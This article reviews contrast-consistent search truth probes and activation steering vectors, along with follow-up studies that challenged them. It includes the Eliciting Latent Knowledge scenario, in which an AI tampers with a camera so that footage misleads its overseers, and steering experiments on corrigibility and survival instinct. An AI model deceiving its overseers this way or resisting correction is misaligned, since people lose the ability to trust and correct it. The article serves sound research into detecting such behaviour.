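# Follow-up studies that undercut early truth probes and steering vectors, and how researchers responded

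## What truth probes and steering vectors were meant to do

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add, while the model is running, to the model's own numbers to change its behaviour, for instance to make its answers more truthful or less flattering.

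Between December 2022 and December 2023, a handful of papers made large claims for truth probes and steering vectors. One reported that a probe could find correct answers without any labelled examples. Others reported that a vector computed in minutes could strengthen or weaken traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Follow-up studies then found that the probe often detected whatever property of the text was most prominent, and that steering vectors worked on some inputs but had the opposite of the intended effect on others.

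Truth probes and steering vectors appealed to people who work on AI safety because a model's output may differ from the information it has encoded internally. A tool that doesn't rely on the output would still work when the output is false.

### Activations, layers and probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in early steering experiments, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer includes attention heads, small units that bring in information from other tokens in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities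 for the next token. The numbers at every point in this process are the model's activations.

Nobody can interpret 1,600 numbers by eye, so the standard tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. To train one with supervision, researchers collect activations for statements they already know to be true or false, adjust the weights until the probe's output matches the labels, and test it on statements not used in training. The weights define a direction in the space of all possible activations, and the probe measures how far a given activation lies along that direction.

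In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on every attention head of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The team reported that probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers, and took this as a sign that intermediate layers contain information about truth that never reaches the output.

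### Eliciting latent knowledge

A supervised probe needs correct labels, which people cannot provide for questions they cannot answer. The best-known statement of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage still looks fine. But a system that predicts this footage accurately must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the tampering produces the footage. The problem is how to extract this latent knowledge, meaning information the model has encoded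 whether or not any output states it.

The obvious approach is to train a question-answering component, a "reporter", on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues explained why it might then be inaccurate on cases too complicated for them. One possible reporter, which they called the direct translator, translates the system's internal picture of the world into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the footage and gives that as its answer. As long as the labels are correct, the two give identical answers on every training example and differ only on the hard cases, where the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the direct translator, and if a labeller ever makes a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better.

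Their report treated this as a theoretical, worst-case problem. A year later, a group at UC Berkeley and Peking University studied a related question by experimenting on existing models.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed searching for a truth direction without labels. They argued that models trained to imitate human text will reproduce human errors, and that models trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), instead uses a logical property that needs no rater, which is that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true. The paper's central claim was that few other features in a language model are likely to have this consistency, so a search for a direction that has it should find truth,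 or something close to it.

The search starts from a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", to form a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$. They run both versions through the model and record the activations, by default those of the last token in the last layer.

The two halves of a pair differ in two ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is of no interest; and one is true while the other is false. To remove the uninteresting difference, Burns and colleagues normalised the halves separately. They computed the average activation of all the "Yes" versions and subtracted it from each of them, then did the same for the "No" versions with their own average:

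$$\tilde{\phi}(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the raw activations and $\mu$ for each group's average. Both groups now have the same centre, so they no longer form separate clusters by answer word.

A linear probe with weights $\theta$ and an offset $b$ then assigns each half a probability of being true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary probe would learn its weights from labels. The CCS probe learns them by minimising the sum of two penalties, or losses, which involve nothing except its own two probabilities:

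$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" half and 0.2 to the "No" half. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Other pairs of values show why the method needs both terms:

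| "Yes" half | "No" half | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reduce the consistency loss to zero by outputting 0.5 for every input, or the confidence loss to zero by outputting 0 for every input. Adding the two losses penalizes both of these solutions. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to reduce the sum, averaged over all the contrast pairs, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The researchers ran this training ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

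To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the same thing, the probability of "Yes" and one minus the probability of "No":

$$\tilde{p}(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right)$$

In the worked example this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". The last two rows of the table show that a probe that marks every true statement as true and one that marks every true statement as false both have a loss of zero, so the loss leaves it ambiguous which reading is correct. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also described how compound statements joined with "and" could, in principle, resolve the ambiguity without labels.

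They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks including sentiment, news topics, story completion and common-sense reasoning. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question outright, without worked examples, and calibrated the model's answers so that they were split evenly between the two options. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and zero-shot prompting 67.2%, which is the headline gain of four points. These averages exclude one model, T0, because its training data had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. A supervised probe, which the researchers treated as a ceiling, averaged 83.7%.

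Two further results bore more directly on latent knowledge than the four-point gain did. First, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to see whether the model would continue the pattern. Most models were unaffected. On UnifiedQA, the exception, zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers caution in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format and not from the falsehoods. Second, a probe trained on one dataset usually worked on the others. Training on Amazon product reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other datasets. The researchers took this as evidence that models may have a general representation of truth, independent of the task, and that CCS approximately finds it.

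They also argued that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations. Their evidence was that CCS often needed very few contrast pairs and that cruder ways of finding prominent directions were nearly as accurate. They wrote that CCS works only if a model can and does evaluate the truth of an input, and that it was unclear when those conditions hold. They had not tested CCS on a model that lies because they knew of no suitable test.

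### Steering vectors

A probe can find a direction that correlates with truth even if the model doesn't use it. Li and colleagues raised this point about CCS. One way to check is to push the activations along the direction while the model is running and see whether the output changes. If it does, the direction is more than a correlate, and researchers can also use it to influence the model's output.

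The simplest recipe of 2023 needed only two short prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, ran GPT-2-XL on a prompt that expressed the property they wanted and on another that expressed its opposite, and recorded the activations of both at the same layer. The difference between the two was the steering vector. They then gave the model an ordinary prompt, multiplied the vector by a strength $c$, and added it at the chosen layer:

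$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

When Turner and colleagues steered the model with a "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". To measure the effect of steering, they built a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, then had the model complete "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed. The method required no labelled data or optimisation, only a search for a suitable layer and strength, and they presented it as needing far less computation than finetuning, the further training of a model's weights.

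*Inference-Time Intervention* targeted truth specifically and used labeled answers. Li and colleagues picked the 48 attention heads whose probes were most accurate. For each head, they took the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. During generation, they shifted the head's output along that direction by a fixed multiple of how much activations normally vary along it. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, this raised the TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot score well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. Stronger shifts produced more answers of that kind, a trade-off the researchers reported themselves.

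They also tried a direction from CCS as a steering vector, in one of the few early experiments to connect the two families of methods. On LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without intervention, 31.2% with a random direction, 33.4% with the CCS direction, and 42.3% with the difference of averages. The same intervention improved accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three question-answering benchmarks unrelated to TruthfulQA.

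In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) wanted to treat reading and steering as a single programme. To find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, they asked a model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a series of statements, recorded the activations, and took the differences between pairs. The first principal component of those differences, the direction along which they vary most, was their reading vector. They used labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true". Projecting a new activation onto the vector estimates the concept, and adding or subtracting the vector, $R' = R \pm v$, strengthens or suppresses it. They applied variants of the procedure to topics including honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text.

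Zou and colleagues reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points over zero-shot accuracy on TruthfulQA, better than all earlier methods. In a separate test, they used the reading vector to pick answers. With Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, this method was right up to 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% under the benchmark's standard scoring. They concluded that models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and attributed much of the low standard score to answers that depart from it. They called such answers dishonest and reserved "untruthful" for answers that are simply false.

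The version of steering that most later tests examined arrived in December 2023. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, kept the subtraction from activation addition but replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds, in order to average out the noise. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters. In one example, the developers would like the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents; answer (A) accepts the change and answer (B) refuses it. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter that shows the behaviour, and the other with the letter that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at that final letter:

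$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in D} \left[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\right]$$

In this formula, $D$ is the dataset, $p$ the question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ the answers with and without the behaviour, and $a_L$ the activations at layer $L$. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so the subtraction should cancel whatever is unrelated to the behaviour. When the model runs, the researchers multiply $v$ by a positive or negative number and add the result at every token after the user's prompt. The method is abbreviated CAA.

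They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, survival instinct and corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They measured the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, averaged over 50 questions not used to build the vector. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised this average from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.45. For survival instinct, the average was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 with the vector added and 0.28 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the average fell in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted.

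The vectors also affected free-text answers, which GPT-4 graded. Llama 2 7B called an all-dessert diet a great idea when the sycophancy vector was added and advised against it when the vector was subtracted. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 0.63 before steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 afterward. Very strong steering degraded the quality of the text, so Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength.

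The researchers also compared CAA with system prompts and finetuning. For most behaviours, steering added to the effect of instructions in the system prompt. For three of the seven, it moved free-text answers beyond what finetuning had achieved, both when increasing the behaviour and when decreasing it. In a forum summary, Turner, who worked on both activation addition and CAA, called the vectors "highly effective" and wrote that the technique generalised better than finetuning and required no extra computation when the model runs.

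Panickssery and colleagues also suggested using CAA in safety testing. Ordinary tests look for inputs that trigger bad behaviour, and they can easily miss some. The researchers suggested that if a model doesn't produce the behaviour even when its activations are steered directly towards it, that would be a stronger guarantee of safety.

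## Reanalyses of the original truth-probe results

Burns and colleagues released their code and reported results for two simpler methods alongside those for CCS, which made the work easy for other researchers to check. From March to November 2023, several of them reran the code, rebuilt the method or reexamined the published results. They disputed the paper's explanation for the average accuracy of 71.2%, but not the figure itself. The explanation was that few features of a language model besides truth are consistent under negation.

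### Probes that nobody had trained

The earliest of these checks was a March 2023 forum post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023). Roger ran a modified version of the original code on two models: UnifiedQA, trained to answer the kind of questions CCS uses, and GPT-J, trained only to predict the next token. Roger kept only the datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so the information was there for CCS to find, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

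The original paper compared CCS with prompting and with a supervised probe, but not with a probe with random weights. Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes at their random starting weights, before any training. On some of the easier datasets, these untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy.

Part of the explanation lies in the scoring. The CCS loss does not settle which side of a probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues kept whichever reading scored better. A probe answers "Yes" when it gives the "Yes" half of the pair a higher probability than the "No" half. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, pointed out that this depends only on the difference between the two activations:

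$$p(x^+) > p(x^-) \iff \theta^T\left(\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-)\right) > 0$$

The offset $b$ cancels, so reversing the sign of every weight in $\theta$ flips every answer. A random set of weights is exactly as likely as the same set with its signs reversed, so random probes would average 50% accuracy if nobody corrected the scores. The correction keeps either the original or the flipped answers, whichever score better. This turns 25% accuracy into 75%, but choosing between them requires the test labels.

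The correction alone cannot produce high accuracy, though. Most test sets in the original paper had 400 questions, on which coin flips would score about 52% after the same correction. To reach 75%, a random direction has to correlate fairly well with the right answers, positively or negatively. That suggests the right answer has a large effect on these models' activations. Burns, replying under the post, also read this as a little more evidence that accurate directions are salient.

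Burns also objected to the post's wording that CCS beat random probes by no huge margin, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He doubted, too, that random probes would reach 75% on most models and datasets. Later results from Fry and colleagues partly support this doubt. Across four sets of activations and five datasets, their random probes averaged 63.9%, but CCS averaged only 71.1%. The untrained probes therefore achieved about two thirds of CCS's gain over 50% chance accuracy. On one model, GPT-Neo, random probes did slightly better than CCS, at 56.0% against 55.1%.

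Roger recommended that later work compare its probes with random ones instead of with 50% accuracy, and Burns agreed. In the Google DeepMind study *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used random probes as the baseline for their experiments and credited Roger.

### Labels in an unsupervised method

Using test labels to orient a probe makes the method not quite unsupervised, but the labels supply only one bit per probe, which is the side that means "true". The compound statements that Burns and colleagues described can supply that bit instead. Suppose the probe puts two statements on opposite sides. One of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the side where the probe puts it is the false side. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used similar logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully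 unsupervised.

Burns and colleagues also used the labels to select the training questions, balancing every dataset so that each of the two answers was correct equally often. This is harder to correct. Angsten and Hays, two newcomers to alignment research, noticed the balancing while trying to replicate the paper. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), they argued that the method depends on this balance because its normalisation step subtracts a separate average from the "Yes" and the "No" versions.

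A small calculation shows the problem. Say that every true statement has the value +1 along the truth direction and every false one −1, and let $f$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The "Yes" versions then average $2f - 1$ and the "No" versions $1 - 2f$. After the subtraction, the gap between the two halves of a pair is:

$$\text{correct answer "Yes": } 4 - 4f \qquad\qquad \text{correct answer "No": } -4f$$

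With balanced data, $f$ is 0.5 and the gaps are 2 and −2, as CCS requires. If 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", the gaps are 0.4 and −3.6. The signs are still right, but real activations scatter around these values, and many of the pairs centered on 0.4 will fall below zero. If every correct answer is "Yes", the gap is zero, because subtracting the average removes all of the truth signal.

To test how much this matters, Angsten and Hays took models and datasets from the original paper and unbalanced the datasets by removing some of the questions with one of the two answers. Accuracy fell considerably at a 20/80 split on IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and at 10/90 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They called CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets, so moderate imbalance does not seem to break it.

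However, severe imbalance is to be expected in the uses that motivated the method. Their example is a probe that checks a long list of AI-generated plans against the question "Is this plan catastrophic to humanity?", where the answer is hopefully "no" nearly every time. Balancing such a list requires already knowing which plans are catastrophic. For safety work, this is arguably a more serious problem than the one about random probes, because a better baseline doesn't solve it.

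### Twenty accurate directions

The original paper treated the CCS direction as an approximation to the model's representation of truth. Roger tested whether it was the only good candidate, using a procedure suggested by Nora Belrose. Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first so that it could not use the same information, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. After twenty rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly, and the drop was especially small for UnifiedQA. Removing the original CCS direction from that model's activations lowered the accuracy of a newly trained CCS probe from 92% to 91%.

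Roger then removed a different direction, the difference between the average activation of the true statements and the average activation of the false ones. If $\Delta$ is that difference, scaled to length one, the operation is:

$$\hat{x} = x - \langle x, \Delta \rangle \Delta$$

Accuracy fell to about 50% for both CCS and a supervised probe. Removing a single direction therefore left a linear probe with no usable information, and CCS had not found that direction.

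An example similar to one Roger gave in the comments helps explain how one deletion can remove everything the probes use, even when twenty accurate directions exist. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with all true statements at (1, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first number classifies every statement correctly. If that number is deleted, a probe that reads the second does just as well. But the averages of the two groups differ along the diagonal, and removing the diagonal moves every point to (0, 0).

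The two probes in this example are at right angles but agree about every statement, which is a problem for Roger's interpretation. Roger concluded that models have many truth-like features, and that picking out the one that matches the model's beliefs would take at least 20 further bits of information. Burns replied that many different planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and that what matters is whether the probes give different answers. Roger's post does not report how often they disagreed. Other readers objected that the pattern might be a fact about linear algebra. One of them reproduced it in synthetic data without a language model, and Roger accepted that nothing in it was specific to neural networks, though he noted that some datasets with outliers behave differently. Finding twenty accurate directions is therefore weak evidence that a model has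 twenty truth-like features.

The evidence does support a narrower conclusion about deleting directions from a model's activations, which researchers sometimes do to test whether the model uses the corresponding concept. If they deleted the CCS direction and the model behaved as before, they would learn very little, because almost all the information would still be there. Burns accepted this. The problem isn't unique to CCS, since Roger found that deleting a supervised probe's direction leaves about as much information behind. The difference of averages, meanwhile, requires labels to compute. It worked better than the CCS direction in the steering experiment by Li and colleagues, which also supports this conclusion.

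### Accurate answers with a high loss

For the last check of the core argument, Roger examined the CCS loss. If the probe has found a feature with the logical structure of truth, its two probabilities should be confident and add up to about one on questions it was not trained on. The original paper did not report the loss on such questions.

To judge whether a loss is low, one needs something to compare it with. Roger used a probe that ignores its input and gives the same probability $p$ to every statement. The smaller of its two probabilities is then $p$, so the confidence loss is $p^2$. The two probabilities add up to $2p$, so the consistency loss is $(2p - 1)^2$. The total is:

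$$L(p) = p^2 + (2p - 1)^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$$

The slope, $10p - 4$, is zero at $p = 0.4$, where the loss is 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2. (The footnote in Roger's post mistakenly has $2p^2 - 1$ in place of $2p - 1$, but this doesn't affect the result.) Answering 0.4 to every question therefore gives a loss of 0.2 without any knowledge of the answers. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on test questions.

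The same probes were still accurate, because accuracy only requires the correct half of a pair to get the higher probability. For example, a probe might give 0.95 to the "Yes" half and 0.90 to the "No" half of a question whose answer is "Yes", rating a statement and its negation both almost certainly true. The consistency loss is 0.85², or about 0.72, and the confidence loss is 0.90², or 0.81. But the averaged estimate is (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525, just above one half, so the answer counts as correct. Roger found that the probes often rated both halves true or both halves false, and usually gave the right one a slightly higher probability. The histogram in the original paper, where the probabilities look well separated, came from the training data. Burns conceded that the paper should have stated this and promised a correction.

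Burns did not think the loss on new questions was very important. CCS needs no labels, so researchers can always add the questions of interest to the training data, and he judged the method by whether the resulting answers are correct. This is a reasonable defence of the method's usefulness, but it doesn't support the explanation that CCS works by finding a consistent feature. A probe whose answers contradict each other on new questions has not found any such feature, so something else must account for its accuracy.

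Fry and colleagues found a related problem when they compared CCS probes on the two halves of a UnifiedQA model, the encoder, which reads the text, and the decoder, which writes the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, the encoder probe gave more confident probabilities but was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. They proposed that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

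### The contrast pairs and the loss function

What does account for the accuracy? In May 2023 Emmons argued in a forum post that the contrast pairs do, and took the evidence from the original paper. Burns and colleagues had also tried two clustering methods that use the same pairs but no consistency loss. Both start from the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair. One of them applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and answers "Yes" or "No" according to which side of zero a pair falls on. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two clumps. In Emmons's reading of the results, CCS averaged 71.2%, the search for clumps 69.8% and PCA 69.2%. (Another version of the paper has 70.2% and 70.1% for the simpler methods.)

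Farquhar and colleagues later described the simpler methods as 97% to 98% as effective as CCS, and their own experiments largely supported this. The comparison is a bit generous to PCA, because CCS gained only four points over prompting, and PCA achieved two of them on Emmons's figures and nearly three on the others. The averages also hide differences between models. PCA beat CCS on RoBERTa, by 65.7% to 62.1%, but lost on T5, by 68.3% to 71.5%. Still, PCA came close to CCS without the consistency term that CCS was designed around.

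Emmons gave a mathematical reason, which Belrose had worked out. Fix a direction, and let $X$ be the score of the "Yes" half of a pair along that direction and $Y$ the score of the "No" half. Normalisation has already set the averages of $X$ and $Y$ to zero. The variance of the differences is therefore just the average of their squares, which multiplies out to:

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[(X - Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[X^2] + E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \;\; \underbrace{-\; 2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

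PCA finds the direction that maximizes this quantity. The first two terms grow as the scores move away from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term is positive when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, as the scores of a statement and its negation should. A pair with scores 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, a pair with scores 1 and 0 contributes 1, and a pair with scores 1 and 1 contributes 0. So PCA on pair differences already rewards most of what the CCS loss rewards, and researchers used it long before they applied it to truth.

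PCA and CCS are not the same, though. PCA rewards a large difference between the two scores and doesn't care what their sum is, whereas CCS wants the sum close to zero as well. Fry and colleagues wrote a loss that makes this trade-off explicit, for weights of length one:

$$L = (\lambda - 1)\,E[(X - Y)^2] + \lambda\,E[(X + Y)^2]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is PCA. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the loss becomes almost entirely a demand that the two scores cancel. When they tuned $\lambda$ to imitate CCS, the best value was always at least 0.9. When they tuned it for accuracy, it was often close to zero, and the resulting probes did better than CCS on three of the four sets of activations (all figures are percentages, averaged over five datasets):

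| Activations | Random | CCS | PCA | New loss, tuned for accuracy | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 81.8 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 75.6 | 86.7 |

Fry and colleagues acknowledged that they used labels to choose $\lambda$ for the 75.6% result. The 73.1% for PCA does not have this problem and is also above CCS. Like Emmons, they concluded that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS and the exact loss is not essential. However, this was a small workshop study of three models, and CCS beat PCA by almost eight points on the UnifiedQA decoder, which is a reason to be cautious about the conclusion.

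In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each half of the CCS loss on its own. Over the five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with the full loss averaged about 96% and those trained with only the confidence loss about 94%. Probes trained with only the consistency loss averaged about 65%, even though that is the part of the loss based on the idea about truth and negation.

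The reason is that a probe can easily satisfy the consistency loss along a direction in which the activations barely vary. Both halves of every pair then score close to zero, so both probabilities are about 0.5 and add up to one. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent this by fixing the length of the weights and excluding directions in which the data did not vary, but accuracy hardly improved. In their analysis, the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions of high variance, which are also the ones PCA finds.

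But they also found cases in which PCA fails and CCS doesn't. When they read the activations at the answer word, as the original paper did, the two methods did equally well. When they read them one token later, at the full stop, PCA was close to chance on three datasets. It scored 51% on statements about cities (CCS scored 98%), 53% on Amazon reviews (93%) and 56% on comparisons (92%). Emmons's point therefore holds for the setting in which Burns and colleagues reported their results, where the contrast between the two answers dominates the activations. Away from the answer word, requiring the two scores to cancel appears to contribute to CCS's accuracy.

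### What the probe responds to

Several of Roger's findings support CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each one, which goes beyond the original paper's tests of transfer from one dataset to another. On datasets where the probes were accurate, runs with different random seeds found roughly the same direction. Roger concluded that CCS finds some property that the datasets share, rather than an unrelated quirk in each.

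The experiments on GPT-J suggest that this property can be fragile. Roger added a short phrase after the answer, such as "That's right!", which doesn't change whether the answer is true. At the last layer, this sometimes sharply reduced the accuracy of CCS but didn't affect a supervised probe. Eight layers earlier, CCS was affected much less. Roger tentatively suggested that the last layer of a model like GPT-J keeps mainly the information needed to predict the next token, so CCS should be applied to the middle layers instead. The problem did not appear in UnifiedQA.

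The shared property may not be truth. Roger wrote that nobody knew whether it corresponded to the model's beliefs. Burns agreed, and doubted that current models have beliefs in any deep sense. Rerunning the experiments on the same data could not have settled the question, because the datasets consist of things like film reviews, news topics and simple inferences, for which people supplied the correct answers. On all of them, a probe that tracks whether an answer is true gets the same score as one that tracks whether a person would call it true, like the direct translator and the human simulator during training. Swapping one loss for another, or a trained probe for a random one, shows which parts of the method produce the accuracy. To find out what the accurate probe responds to, researchers needed questions on which truth and some other prominent feature give different answers.

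## Proofs that the consistency loss does not single out truth

Before experimenting with such questions, Farquhar and colleagues asked what the CCS loss permits for any model and any data. Two short theorems in their December 2023 paper prove that every yes-or-no property of a question meets the loss's requirement of consistency under negation just as well as truth does.

### A zero-loss probe for every labelling

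Take any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, and call it $h$. The rule could be "the correct answer is Yes", but it could just as well be "the question has an even number of letters". Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" half of each contrast pair the probability $h$ and the "No" half the probability $1 - h$:

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The first theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its answers are exactly those of $h$. The proof consists of putting the two probabilities into the loss:

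$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

The second line holds because $h$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always zero. Both losses are squares, so neither can be lower than zero. The averaged estimate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h + 1 - (1 - h))$, which is $h$.

As an example, let $h$ be 1 if a question begins with "Are" and 0 if it begins with "Is":

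| Question | Correct answer | $h$ | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | Yes |
| Are whales fish? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | No |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 | No |

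The total loss is zero, even though the probe is wrong about whales and Paris. A probe that answered all four questions correctly would also have a loss of zero, as would a probe for any of the other 14 ways to label four questions. For 400 questions, the number of labellings has 121 digits. The loss is the same for all of them because it compares only the two halves of each pair, so it penalises a probe for contradicting itself about whales but not for being consistently wrong about them.

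### Changing a probe's answers without changing its loss

A real CCS probe never reaches a loss of exactly zero, because the function $\sigma$ only produces values strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem covers these probes too. It shows that for any probe $p$ and any labelling $g$, there is another probe with the same loss as $p$ that gives the answers in $g$.

To construct it, go through the questions one at a time. If $p$ already gives the answer that $g$ requires, leave both of its probabilities alone. If not, replace each probability with one minus itself. The averaged estimate $\tilde{p}$ then becomes $1 - \tilde{p}$, so the answer flips. (An estimate of exactly 0.5 is an exception, since it stays at 0.5.) Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two original probabilities, the consistency loss after the replacement is:

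$$\left[(1 - p^+) - (1 - (1 - p^-))\right]^2 = \left[1 - p^+ - p^-\right]^2 = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2$$

The last expression is the consistency loss of the original probe.

The confidence loss needs a correction before the argument works. In its original form it rewards probabilities near zero and ignores those near one. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers it from 0.04 to 0.01. The original loss does therefore prefer one of the two answers, but only because it favours low numbers, which has nothing to do with truth. The same bias explains why the best constant answer in Roger's calculation was 0.4, when 0.6 should have been equally good. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this bias and used a symmetric version, both here and in their experiments:

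$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-\}^2$$

The replacement swaps the first two numbers in the brackets with the last two, so the smallest stays the same. For 0.9 and 0.2, the smallest number is 0.1 before and after. Squaring it and adding the consistency loss gives a total of 0.02 in both cases.

### Existence, training and linear probes

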